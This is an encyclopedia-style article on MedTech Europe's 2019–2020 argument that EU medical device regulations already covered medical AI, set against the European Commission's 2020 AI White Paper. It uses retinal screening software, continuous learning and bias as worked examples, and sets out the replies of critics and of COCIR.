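# MedTech Europe's response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

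## The White Paper, the ethics guidelines and EU medical device law

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), published a White Paper on artificial intelligence (AI), a consultation document with options for a future EU law. The Commission proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI and listed healthcare among the sectors where it expected such AI. EU law already regulated software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device, and MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical device makers, responded that this law already covered medical AI. The same disagreement continued in the lobbying over the AI Act, the general AI law that the EU adopted in 2024.

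### MedTech Europe

MedTech Europe began in October 2012 as an alliance of two older bodies, according to its *About us* page. EDMA represented makers of in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on blood, tissue and other samples from the body, and Eucomed represented makers of medical devices. Michael Strübin, then the association's digital health director, counted more than 130 multinational corporations and more than 50 medical technology associations among its members in *Stakeholder perspective* (2020), a set of slides for an EU forum on big data. MedTech Europe now reports more than 140 corporations and more than 45 associations.

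MedTech Europe (2018) said that one of its tasks was to contribute actively to EU health policy and legislation, and it tells prospective members that they need representation because the EU makes or influences more and more of the decisions that affect their business. In a paper dated 10 September 2020, it replied to the inception impact assessment, an outline of options for an AI law on which the Commission invited comment after the White Paper. In that paper, MedTech Europe (2020) said it had recently answered the White Paper consultation and had taken part as an expert in the healthcare workshops of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of outside advisers to the Commission.

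### How device law works

Two EU regulations of April 2017 govern medical devices. The medical devices regulation (2017/745, the MDR) covers devices in general, including bandages, pacemakers and software. The in vitro diagnostic regulation (2017/746, the IVDR) covers tests on samples and the software that interprets the results.

Programs that screen photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, such as EyeArt from the American company Eyenuk, show how the MDR works. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, a study from Oslo, describes how EyeArt is used. The clinic uploads two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and one on the optic nerve. A deep-learning system then grades the severity of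 the disease and returns a screening recommendation.

The manufacturer first defines the software's **intended purpose**, which is the use stated on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. If that use is the diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment of disease, the software is a medical device. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), non-binding advice from a committee of member-state representatives, breaks the question into steps. The software must do more than store, transmit or search data, must act for the benefit of individual patients, and must have a medical purpose. A program that looks for retinopathy in retinal photographs meets all three conditions, while an archive of those photographs fails the first. The amount of harm the software could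 do is not considered at this stage. The technique isn't either, because the guidance defines software as instructions that turn input data into output data, which covers both neural networks and hand-written formulas.

A product's **risk class** reflects the harm it could cause and determines how much outside checking it gets. The MDR has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Software has its own provision, Rule 11, because its dangers are mostly indirect, such as giving a doctor the wrong information. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions starts in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software for monitoring the body's processes is in class IIa,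 or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. Little software should fall there, because the Medical Device Coordination Group considers the wording on diagnostic and therapeutic decisions applicable to medical device software in general.

Retinal products have nonetheless ended up in several classes. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 35 AI products for analysing eye images with EU approval, most of them for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Twenty-three were in class IIa, ten in class I and one in class IIb. Some of the class I products are older than the MDR, and one dates from 2012. NICE's *AI technologies for detecting diabetic retinopathy* (2021), a briefing from the British body that assesses treatments, lists EyeArt as class IIa,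 but the Oslo study lists it as class IIb under the MDR. Two competitors with MDR certificates are also in different classes. RetCAD is in class IIa according to Med-Tech News, and LuxIA is in class IIb according to Ophthalmology Times Europe's *LuxIA receives CE-MDR certification*. For comparison, the coordination group's worked example of image software that diagnoses melanoma, a skin cancer, is in class III.

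Whatever its class, the product has to meet the safety and performance requirements in Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). The manufacturer must reduce risks through design where it can, add protective measures such as alarms for the risks that remain, and then give users warnings and, where appropriate, training. It must also tell users about any residual risk and allow for their knowledge, training and working conditions. In retinal screening, an automatic check that rejects blurred photographs is one plausible measure of this kind. Ong and colleagues reviewed 36 products, one of which had approval only in the United States, and found that 21 came with a system for assessing image quality.

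The manufacturer then carries out a **clinical evaluation**, assembling evidence that the device does what the manufacturer claims. A program advertised as detecting retinopathy cannot carry the CE marking without clinical evidence for that claim. The evidence goes into a file that outsiders generally do not see. Ong and colleagues found no public copy of the clinical evidence behind any of the EU approvals, and no published performance study for seven of the 36 products.

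**Conformity assessment** checks that a product meets these requirements before it is sold. The maker of a class I program can certify it alone. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms* explains that notified bodies are private entities and that what manufacturers send them is often confidential. The EU has no central certifier of devices like the US Food and Drug Administration. After a successful assessment, the manufacturer affixes the **CE marking**, which declares that the product meets applicable EU law, and may sell the product in every member state.

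Once a device is on the market, the MDR requires its manufacturer to collect data on how it performs in use, report serious incidents to national authorities and correct faults. The manufacturer must also write periodic safety reports, every year for class IIb and III devices and at least every two years for class IIa devices.

The IVDR follows the same sequence but uses classes A to D. Software that sorts cervical smears into normal and suspicious falls under the IVDR, in class C. The screening program stays under the MDR because a retinal photograph is not a sample from the body.

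Neither regulation applied yet when the Commission published the White Paper. The MDR was due to apply from 26 May 2020, but in April 2020 the European Parliament and the Council postponed it to 26 May 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The IVDR applied from 26 May 2022, as planned. Throughout the consultation, manufacturers were therefore still certifying products under the directives of the 1990s while preparing for the new rules. According to the proposal to revise both regulations, these rules required more clinical evidence and a more robust conformity assessment than the directives had.

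### The ethics guidelines

The Commission began its work on AI with non-binding guidelines. In 2018 it set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The seven requirements in the guidelines are human autonomy and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and proper data management; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; the wellbeing of society and the environment; and accountability.

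To make the requirements usable, the group attached an assessment list, a checklist for companies to apply to their own systems. More than 350 organisations tested it in the second half of 2019 and sent comments. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the main result of these comments was that existing law already reflected a number of the requirements but, in many economic sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission did not say whether medical devices were among those sectors. The final list came out in July 2020, on the same day as the summary of the White Paper consultation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

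### What the White Paper proposed

The Commission started from the position that EU law on product safety, liability and fundamental rights applies whether or not a product contains AI. It then listed five weaknesses in that law.

- **Enforcement.** The opacity of AI systems makes it hard to detect and prove a breach of the law, or to establish who is liable.
- **Scope.** Product safety law applies to products and not to services, health services included, and outside some sectors it is unclear whether it covers software sold on its own. Medical software is the Commission's example of a sector with explicit rules.
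- **Change after sale.** Software updates and machine learning can create risks that did not exist when the product went on the market, and the law concentrates on that moment.
- **Responsibility.** The producer answers for the whole product, but the rules can become unclear when somebody else adds AI to it later.
- **The idea of safety.** Existing law does not explicitly address some dangers that AI can bring, such as cyberattacks or harm from a lost connection.

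These findings concerned EU product law as a whole, and the Commission did not check which of them applied to the MDR. It concluded that a new law specifically on AI might be needed, in addition to adjustments to existing legislation.

Such a law would apply mainly to high-risk applications. Under the Commission's proposal, an application would have to meet two criteria to count as high-risk. First, it must be used in a sector where significant risks are to be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. Second, it must be used in such a way that significant risks are likely, for instance a risk of injury or death. The Commission noted that a flaw in a hospital's appointment system will not normally pose a risk that justifies legislation, even though the system is used in healthcare.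 A few uses, including recruitment and the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data, would count as high-risk in any sector.

Retinal screening would almost certainly have met both parts, since a missed case can cost a patient their sight. Lawyers at Covington expected any digital health product with an AI component that could affect a person's physical health to meet them too (Inside Privacy, 2020).

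For high-risk AI the Commission envisaged requirements of six kinds:

- **Training data** broad enough to cover the relevant scenarios and representative enough to avoid prohibited discrimination, for example by gender or ethnicity.
- **Records** of how the developer chose the data and how it programmed, trained and tested the system, and in some cases the data sets themselves.
- **Information** for users on what the system is for, its limits and its expected accuracy, together with a notice to citizens when they are dealing with a machine and this is not obvious.
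- **Robustness and accuracy** over the whole life of the system, including reproducible results and resistance to attempts to manipulate the data or the algorithm.
- **Human oversight**, which could mean that a person approves each output before it takes effect, reviews it afterwards, or watches the system in operation and can switch it off. Limits that the designer builds in were a further possibility.
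- **Special rules** for remote biometric identification.

The Covington lawyers judged that these requirements went beyond the MDR, which does not expressly mention AI. They also pointed out that a device manufacturer might struggle to meet some of the requirements if it had bought the AI from another company.

A conformity assessment before sale would verify compliance and might include checks of the algorithms and training data. Systems that keep learning in use might need repeated assessments. If a system failed the assessment because of its data, the developer would have to fix the problem, for instance by retraining the system in the EU.

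The White Paper said little about how its proposals would fit with medical device law. Sectoral legislation would continue to govern the matters it already addressed, with medical devices given as the first example, although the Commission added that this legislation might need updating. The new assessments would form part of any existing conformity procedures, and the authorities for medical devices would keep their powers. A footnote distinguished AI that informs physicians, AI that informs patients directly and AI that performs medical tasks on a patient, and said that the Commission was still examining the safety and liability questions specific to healthcare. Inside Privacy commented that it remained unclear whether or how the Commission would change the device rules.

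### The consultation

The Commission first set a deadline of 19 May 2020 for comments. It kept the consultation open until 14 June, according to its results page, and published a summary on 17 July. An online questionnaire on support for AI development, options for regulation, and safety and liability drew 1,215 responses. Wahl (2020), in *Commission*, a note for the legal journal *eucrim*, reports more than 1,250 contributions, which presumably include papers sent in without the questionnaire.

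The Commission's explanatory memorandum to its AI Act proposal of April 2021 divided the 1,215 respondents by type: 406 individuals, 352 companies and business associations, 160 civil society organisations (including trade unions and consumer groups), 152 academic and research institutions, 73 public authorities and 72 others. The question that mattered most to the device industry was whether AI needed new legislation. Science|Business (2020) reported that 42 per cent of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 33 per cent thought changes to existing legislation could deal with AI, and 3 per cent considered current legislation sufficient. Among respondents from industry and business, 54.6 per cent agreed that any new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications.

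## MedTech Europe's case that existing rules already cover medical AI

By September 2020 MedTech Europe held that existing legislation was sufficient for AI in medical technology. It accepted that industries without comprehensive safety rules might need an AI law, but wanted any such law to exclude medical devices. It developed this position over ten months, starting with two papers it published on 28 November 2019, before the White Paper.

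### The papers of November 2019

MedTech Europe replied to the pilot of the expert group's assessment list in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare* (2019). It observed that AI in medical technology will generally count as software under the MDR or the IVDR, and so already has to meet their safety and performance rules. It also listed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data; the Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for damage from defective products; advertising law; and the industry's own codes of conduct. MedTech Europe argued that any assessment of medical AI would have to reflect all of these.

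The association then discussed in detail the four of the expert group's seven requirements that it found most distinctive for its industry. It cited the most law on accountability. A company must show the authorities that its product is safe and performs as claimed before selling it, and must run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling its work. Authorities can audit the company, which must also monitor the product in use and report harm. If a product still injures someone, product liability law applies. The association acknowledged, however, that no standard existed for auditing AI systems that evolve, and that companies used anything from general risk assessment to dedicated AI audit programmes.

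MedTech Europe's case on technical robustness relied on standards. IEC 62304 sets out how to develop and maintain medical software, and ISO 14971 sets out how to manage a device's risks. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, had also issued guidance on sorting medical software by risk and on the clinical evidence it needs.

The sections on human oversight and transparency cite much less law. MedTech Europe supported AI that informs healthcare professionals and leaves responsibility with people, and it wrote that decisions based on data sets should always involve human oversight. It proposed to support this through training and a dialogue between professionals, patients, industry and policymakers, rather than through a provision of the MDR. On transparency, it distinguished between telling people that a device contains AI, describing the system's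 logic, and giving access to the algorithm or to representative training data. It committed its members to training users to explain results to patients, and it cited its own code of ethical business practice. Where a manufacturer had built in another company's algorithm, traceability would be limited to disclosing which AI applications the product used. The White Paper later named both subjects as gaps in the law of many sectors.

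The association dealt briefly with the other three requirements. It considered privacy already well regulated. It called fairness extremely important but saw a shortage of adequate data sets as the main difficulty, since historical data can carry old biases into new decisions. To address this, it proposed better access to data.

In 2019, MedTech Europe asked for guidance to supplement the existing framework. It wanted international guidance, not limited to healthcare, on data curation, bias in data acquisition, data management, the robustness and fairness of algorithms, and monitoring and feedback. It also wanted non-binding guidance on product liability, for example on when software counts as a product. It said that highly autonomous models that change often might need further guidance or an international regulatory approach, so that regulators could approve a rapid series of improvements,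 and it cited an April 2019 proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration as a reference. In a footnote, it conceded that device law would not apply to some systems that change themselves. It objected to detailed legislation, which it thought too slow to keep up with technical and social change.

The second paper of that day, MedTech Europe's *Artificial Intelligence in MedTech* (2019), was a general position paper. It covered regulation, data, skills and funding, and gave more space to fragmented health data than to the law. Its examples of useful AI included systems that screen images for diabetic retinopathy and return a result in less than a minute. MedTech Europe wrote that the key legal challenge was to determine how AI fits into frameworks "sometimes designed for an analogue world".

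The position paper also endorsed two of the expert group's recommendations: that the Commission first map and evaluate all existing EU laws relevant to AI, and that AI regulation be based on risk and general principles. Neither recommendation would exempt medical devices from a future law, and the association did not ask for an exemption.

### From the White Paper to the inception impact assessment

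MedTech Europe welcomed the White Paper in a statement on 21 February 2020, two days after its publication. The association agreed that the Commission should weigh different types of risk when considering AI-specific rules. It said future legislation "should consider existing (sectoral) rules" and the specific features of the health sector, and should keep innovative products accessible to patients. It also called for a harmonised governance framework based on ethical principles. On 3 March, the association announced in *The impact of the new EU AI & Data strategies' on digital health* (2020) that it would take part in the consultation.

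MedTech Europe also had another way to reach the Commission. In April 2020, the expert group held workshops on how its policy recommendations applied to particular sectors, and MedTech Europe attended the healthcare workshop on 23 April by invitation. Participants discussed what to take into account given the MDR, the IVDR and the needs of healthcare.

Two accounts of the workshops' outcome differ in emphasis. DIGITALEUROPE, a digital industry trade association, was a member of the expert group. Its *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) reported that participants thought existing law, combined with the ethics guidelines, provided a good framework for trustworthy AI, and that problems outside the scope of existing rules were rare. A summary of the group's own report, *HLEGAI Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations for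 Trustworthy AI*, lists themes including the need for safeguards on transparency, explainability and safety, and for AI to reduce existing biases. Both accounts mention shortages of skills and problems with data. The first supports MedTech Europe's case more directly, but it comes from another industry association.

MedTech Europe mentioned in its September paper that it had made a submission to the White Paper consultation, which came in the same period. Wahl noted that the Commission's report on the consultation linked to all contributions and position papers, so the submission should be among them. However, no copy has been found, so its content can only be inferred.

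In its September paper, the association wrote that, as it had suggested "in previous consultations", anyone assessing the need for an AI law should look at how existing regulations apply to AI, find out whether gaps exist, and avoid overlapping or conflicting rules. The association therefore probably asked in its submission for a check for gaps first. It is unknown whether it also asked for medical devices to be excluded.

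Replies from other businesses offer some context but cannot replace the missing information. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultations from companies, non-governmental organisations, research institutes and others in the EU. Businesses worried less about the downsides of AI than the other groups and favoured laxer rules, but all groups supported EU regulation with some mandatory requirements.

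MedTech Europe kept to its February wording in public. At an online event reported on 1 July, it asked for a balanced regulatory environment for AI, "considering existing legislation". Werner Stengg, the AI expert in the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, also spoke at the event.

### The argument of September 2020

The Commission published its inception impact assessment on 23 July and accepted comments until 10 September, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). MedTech Europe replied on the last day with a nine-page paper, its fullest argument that existing rules already cover medical AI.

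MedTech Europe wrote that AI in healthcare is usually a method for developing and running other products, not a separate entity. It concluded that the rules for medical software apply to AI "with an intended medical purpose", whether the AI is part of a device or a program sold on its own.

The Commission was concerned that "in principle stand-alone software is not explicitly covered by EU product safety legislation" (quoted in Keidanren, 2020). Medical device law does cover such software. MedTech Europe added that the law is much stricter on software with a medical purpose than on other software, because the manufacturer has to prove that the product is safe, performs as intended and brings a clinical benefit.

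The association then went through the risks in the Commission's document and matched each to an existing duty.

| Concern | Existing duty, according to MedTech Europe |
|---|---|
| Safety | Reduce risks as far as possible before implementing a design (Annex I of the MDR and IVDR) |
| Traceability, documentation and transparency | Keep a technical file on design, suppliers, tests and clinical data beyond the lifetime of the device model; label the product; process personal data transparently |
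| Opaque "black box" systems | Test usability under the standard IEC 62366; validate performance in the clinical evaluation |
| Risk management | Manage risks before and after launch, typically under ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 |
| Surveillance after sale | Follow a surveillance plan; update the clinical evaluation and the safety reports |
| Privacy | Comply with the GDPR, including privacy by design |
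| Cybersecurity | Meet the software security requirements in Annex I, with the help of EU guidance from 2019 |
| Changes to the product | Assess how a change affects safety and effectiveness; agree procedures with the notified body |

Most of these pairings are straightforward because the duties apply to all medical software. The black box and product changes are harder because they involve properties that set machine learning apart from older software.

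A black box is a system whose workings people cannot follow from input to output. A neural network may grade a retinal photograph correctly even though no one can say which features led to the grade. MedTech Europe answered that device law requires checks on the system's results and on how people use it. The clinical evaluation has to establish how well the system performs, and usability testing examines whether the intended users can work with it safely. In retinal screening, for example, clinic staff must understand the program's recommendations. The association claimed only that these procedures limit the risk.

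The Commission had written that product law "presupposes 'static' products, while AI systems can evolve". MedTech Europe replied that manufacturers must already assess how a change affects safety and effectiveness, and must work out with their notified body how to initiate, assess and release changes. It said the same applied to continuous learning products, which keep adapting to new data in use. It cited section 4.9 of Annex VII, which concerns the procedures that notified bodies must have for assessing changes. The association added that guidance on the subject would help industry and regulators, but belonged under the MDR and IVDR.

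The list has no separate entries for human oversight or discrimination. On both subjects, MedTech Europe referred the Commission to its November 2019 reply, where it had named training and dialogue as the means of oversight but had not discussed fairness in depth.

Finally, MedTech Europe argued that a second law would duplicate existing device law or conflict with it. Device law already sorts products into risk classes, and medical AI can fall into any of them. A general AI law would add its own "high risk" category. MedTech Europe complained that the Commission had recognised the difference between such classifications without explaining how to reconcile them. Most retinal screening software, for example, has been in class IIa, the second-lowest, but would almost certainly have counted as high-risk under the White Paper. Its makers would then have had to meet two sets of requirements based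 on different assessments of the same risk.

The Commission had partly accepted that existing rules covered medical AI. As Inside Privacy reported in 2020, it noted that EU law, including medical device law, already gave people a high level of protection, and it aimed its proposals at the risks that remained. The dispute was therefore about whether any such risks remained for devices. MedTech Europe asked for a sector-specific assessment of whether device law left a material gap, but it also stated that existing law sufficiently covered the risks the Commission had identified.

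### Answers to the five options

The inception impact assessment set out a baseline and four alternatives, and MedTech Europe responded to each from its sector's perspective.

Option 0 was to leave EU policy unchanged. The association thought an AI law might be unnecessary unless the gap assessment found a material risk that the MDR and IVDR did not sufficiently address. Industries without a law like the MDR made a similar argument. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2020) pointed out that AI was already subject to EU laws and urged lawmakers to ensure that those laws were implemented before proposing anything new.

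Option 1 was "soft law", meaning non-binding measures. MedTech Europe supported many of its principles and suggested that industry lead the work on principles for medical AI. It preferred the word "guidance" to "soft law", but also gave guidance as an example of soft law. Guidance could explain how to validate products with unusual features such as continuous learning. It could also use case studies to clarify liability, such as who is responsible when several companies contribute to an AI product, or whether a producer is liable if a cyberattack exploits a failure in its software. The association argued that the CE marking already stood for safe products, in answer to the possible objection that soft law would not win the public's trust.

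Option 2 was a voluntary labelling scheme. MedTech Europe advised caution because its members' products already carry a compulsory label, the CE marking, and a second one might confuse people. Labels also cost money, especially for products whose labels change often.

Option 3 was a law with binding requirements. The association accepted that this might be appropriate for high-risk AI in sectors without comprehensive rules. For its own sector, it asked that any horizontal regulation "explicitly excludes medical technologies regulated by MDR or IVDR", which was its most far-reaching request. It expected that, without this exclusion, conflicting rules would disrupt design and approval and delay patients' access to new products. It also warned that companies might invest less in medical AI. It gave no estimate of the delay or the cost.

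Option 4 combined the others. MedTech Europe noted that the Commission had described it only briefly. In MedTech Europe's reading, which supported its case, options 0 and 1 would apply to AI under the MDR and IVDR, and the Commission could consider options 2 and 3 for high-risk AI that those regulations did not cover.

The paper also sets out fallback positions in case the Commission went ahead with a new law. MedTech Europe wanted such a law to regulate AI by its intended use, not its technology, and to define "high risk" as narrowly as possible. Where AI formed part of a device, it wanted enforcement to stay with the bodies that already dealt with devices, including the notified bodies and the Medical Device Coordination Group.

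The request for an exclusion went well beyond MedTech Europe's February statement. A law can "consider" device rules by adding requirements to the assessment that devices already undergo, roughly as the White Paper envisaged, but an exclusion would prevent this. MedTech Europe did not explain the change. The July document may have prompted it by presenting a binding law as a separate option, but the White Paper had already proposed binding requirements, and without the text of the submission it is unclear when the association first made the request. Its public summary of 10 September kept the milder wording, that the Commission should take existing regulations into account, and did not mention an exclusion.

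### COCIR's parallel position

COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy, electromedical devices and health IT, reached the same conclusion. In its surviving reply to the White Paper, submitted on 14 June 2020, the last day of the consultation, COCIR told the Commission that the MDR provided an adequate framework for safe and reliable AI in healthcare, with sufficiently strong safeguards both before and after sale. It wrote that the MDR and the Product Liability Directive also covered the safety and liability problems the Commission had identified. It said that other measures should follow only after a thorough assessment and should be consistent with existing ones.

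COCIR also criticised the White Paper's definition of high risk for ignoring the probability and severity of harm and the number of people affected. This was not entirely fair, since the second criterion was whether significant risks were likely. Its stronger complaint was that the definition did not compare the risk of using an AI system with the risk of not using it. This matters in medicine because patients may be in danger before any technology is involved. A screening program that misses some cases of retinopathy may still save the sight of people who would otherwise have gone unexamined.

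On 10 September, the day of MedTech Europe's paper, COCIR (2020) told the Commission that it saw no need for "novel regulatory frameworks" for AI-based medical devices. It based this view on a long legal analysis it had just presented on the Commission's online AI forum. Both associations represent manufacturers who would have to comply with a second law, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But COCIR's analysis gives more detail on points MedTech Europe had covered only in general terms.

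Products that learn in use are the main example. In the updated 2021 edition of *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation*, COCIR proposed that the manufacturer write an algorithm change protocol, a plan fixed in advance for how the software may change. Assessors would examine the protocol as part of the technical documentation before the product was sold. A manufacturer that later made significant changes to the protocol would have to update its clinical evaluation and go through a new conformity assessment. COCIR also wanted standards to require manufacturers to tell users whether a product learns in use, within what limits, and whether people can control the changes.

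COCIR also discussed human oversight in more depth, and was less categorical than MedTech Europe had been in 2019. People can supervise a system only if they understand its current state and have the time and means to intervene. An eye surgery robot may work too fast or too precisely for people to supervise it, and removing human supervision may then be safer. In such cases COCIR recommended continuous monitoring and periodic review of patient outcomes.

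COCIR also argued in the analysis that AI had been used safely and effectively in medical devices for decades, which showed that EU device law was adequate. However, most of that use took place under the older directives, because the MDR began to apply only in the month the updated edition appeared.

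## The case that device law leaves gaps

In 2020, a medical journal, a federation of patients' organisations and a health innovation network also replied to the White Paper, and legal scholars published their own analyses. Several of them saw problems in the existing rules that MedTech Europe had played down, but they disagreed on whether a new law was the remedy.

### The critics of 2020

The French medical journal Prescrire went furthest, asking in *Consultation sur le Livre blanc sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2020) for EU legislation specific to AI-based health technologies. The law would cover the quality and transparency of data and algorithms, and the evaluation, authorisation and monitoring of products. Prescrire wanted authorisation to follow the model used for medicines and opposed copying the certification of high-risk medical devices. It considered the weaknesses of device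 certification well known, both in assessing performance and safety and in access to data. It gave no evidence for these weaknesses, but the Commission's questionnaire limited each answer to 500 characters.

Prescrire also rejected the White Paper's definition of high risk. The Commission had named hospital appointment systems as an example of AI that does not normally need legislation. Prescrire replied that a scheduling failure could cancel a transplant, and that all AI in healthcare should count as high-risk. Device law does not cover appointment software, because it has no medical purpose. MedTech Europe made its claim only for AI with an intended medical purpose, so this example doesn't refute it, but the claim leaves out hospital software that Prescrire considers high-risk.

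The legal scholars were more guarded. Cohen, Evgeniou and colleagues (2020), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a *Lancet Digital Health* article, discussed the Commission's plans more than device law. They saw difficulties with the emphasis on European values and European data, with AI systems that change after approval, and with trade-offs between privacy, cybersecurity, accuracy and intellectual property. They concluded that the Commission's approach would be harder to implement in healthcare, a conclusion MedTech Europe could have endorsed. Schneeberger, Stöger and Holzinger (2020), in *The European Legal Framework for Medical AI*, analysed current data protection, product approval and liability law and found "problems and ambiguities regarding AI" in them. They expected the Commission's planned law to apply to most medical AI.

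EIT Health, an EU-supported network of about 150 companies, universities and healthcare organisations, took a middle position. A small group that included staff of the device makers Philips, Siemens and Boston Scientific wrote its *Contribution to the discussion on the European Commission’s Data Strategy* (2020), without seeking consensus. It reported that the MDR and IVDR "assume that the device is a fixed item" and do not cover health services, although AI increasingly allows companies to sell a service instead of a product. It recommended adapting the existing rules to AI, and for services it preferred codes of conduct to EU legislation. The group thus described a gap that MedTech Europe disputed, but largely agreed with the association about the remedy.

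### Software that keeps learning

A regulator approving a program that can learn has to decide whether to authorise only the version it examined or also whatever the program becomes as it learns. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) called this the "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*. The first option gives up much of the potential benefit of machine learning, and the second means approving something nobody has yet tested. Three of the four authors raised the problem again in the *Lancet Digital Health* article.

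Within ten months, MedTech Europe took two positions on whether device law covers AI systems that keep learning. In a footnote to its November 2019 paper, the association wrote that the MDR and IVDR "would not apply" to AI systems whose performance and safety change during use "without explicit manufacturer involvement", though the regulations provided a good model for dealing with them. In September 2020, it told the Commission that the existing rules on changes did apply to continuous learning products. The two statements are compatible if the later one refers only to products whose learning the manufacturer controls, but the association did not make that distinction when it discussed changes.

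In its 2021 analysis, COCIR wrote that manufacturers may sell a device that changes within boundaries set in advance, provided that the conformity assessment covered those boundaries, but not one intended to change beyond them. If COCIR is right, the footnote misdescribed the law, because device law does apply to systems that learn without limits and keeps them off the market.

Annex VII of the MDR, which MedTech Europe cited in 2020, is weaker support than it appears because it sets requirements for notified bodies, not manufacturers. Section 4.9, as adopted in 2017, requires notified bodies to have procedures and contracts under which manufacturers submit planned changes for approval, including changes to a device's approved design or intended use. The section therefore applies to manufacturers only through their contracts with notified bodies.

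Other provisions bind manufacturers directly. COCIR pointed to Article 10(9), under which a manufacturer's quality management system must deal with changes to its devices. Annex IX of the MDR, which describes one route to certification, requires the manufacturer to tell the notified body about any planned substantial change to the quality management system or the range of devices it covers. The same annex requires approval for changes that could affect a device's safety or performance, but only for class III devices and certain class IIb implants, so the requirement does not cover retinal screening software. MedTech Europe was right that manufacturers have duties when they change a product, but it cited the wrong provision. For class I software, no notified body is involved, and the manufacturer judges its own changes.

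Three versions of a retinal screening program show how far these rules go:

- **Retraining in the laboratory.** The manufacturer trains the program on new photographs and wants to release the result as version 2. It can assess the change and submit it to the notified body before release.
- **Learning within limits.** The program adjusts itself to each clinic's camera, but must still detect, say, 90 per cent of cases in a fixed set of test photographs. If the notified body examined this limit before the product went on sale, COCIR's reading allows it.
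- **Open-ended learning.** The program learns from the diagnoses that eye doctors enter later. After a year it refers fewer patients, or has begun to react to signs of another disease. Nobody planned this change, so nobody could have submitted it for approval.

The law protects patients from the third program to the extent that manufacturers cannot lawfully sell it, but it provides no way to approve such a product. VDE's *Market access of continuous learning AI systems in medicine*, an undated paper from a German technical association, reported that continuous learning systems had no approval as medical devices in the EU, because they have no fixed state of development.

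Caution also has drawbacks for software that does not learn in use. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, complained that every major update of a model required extensive new documentation and validation. Some of them worked for health software companies, which gave them an interest in lighter rules. But slow updates can also harm patients. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, a 2023 legal article, points out that a learning system may develop a bias against older people after approval, and that the approval procedure for changes can then delay the correction.

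A certificate for a device that keeps learning in use would be the best evidence for MedTech Europe's position, especially if the notified body published the limits and tests it had accepted. The recent literature suggests that manufacturers still have little to guide them. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies published between 2018 and 2025 and found no generally accepted standards for managing changes to medical AI. Most guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group did not mention AI, and companies were using American guidance to work through EU procedures.

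### Bias and unequal accuracy

A screening program can be accurate on average and still fail a particular group of patients. Suppose a manufacturer tests its program on 1,000 people with retinopathy, 900 of whom were well represented in the training data and 100 poorly. If the program detects 95 per cent of cases in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller one, it detects 92.5 per cent overall. That proves a manufacturer's claim to detect 90 per cent of cases, but the program misses 30 per cent of cases in the smaller group, compared with 5 per cent in the larger.

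In its reply to the Commission, *Public consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the European Patients’ Forum (2020) warned that clinical trials and training data often under-represent specific groups, and that bias might also affect patients with rare or multiple diseases.

MedTech Europe's case is weakest on bias. In 2019 it wrote that bias in healthcare "is addressed via medical ethics", and its 2020 list of risks left bias out. Medical ethics cannot replace a legal duty on manufacturers, because even a conscientious doctor cannot correct for a difference in accuracy that nobody has measured.

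The MDR supports a better argument than the one MedTech Europe made. COCIR says device law requires minimising bias. It also notes that the instructions for use must specify, where applicable, the patients a device is for, its accuracy and its limitations. A manufacturer needs a new conformity assessment to extend a device to patients on whom it was never validated. Together with the general duty to reduce risks as far as possible, these rules give a notified body good grounds to ask for results by age, sex or ethnicity.

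The device rules do not require representative training data or equal accuracy across groups. COCIR opposed compulsory certification of training data because bias can enter at other stages of development and manufacturers do not always have access to the data. Testing the finished product checks its accuracy more directly, but it reveals unequal performance only if the test includes enough patients from each group and somebody compares the groups' results.

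Some unequal treatment may not count as a safety problem. Suppose a program rejects more photographs of older patients because cataracts make the images cloudy, and the clinic examines these patients by hand. No disease goes undetected, but older people wait longer for a result. A law about safety and performance offers no obvious remedy for this. The Medical Device Coordination Group (2025) has since written that the AI Act complements the MDR and IVDR with requirements for AI-specific risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. MedTech Europe had wanted this group to keep its role in medical AI, so its description is some evidence of a gap. But the group was explaining a law already adopted, and had not investigated whether device law fell short.

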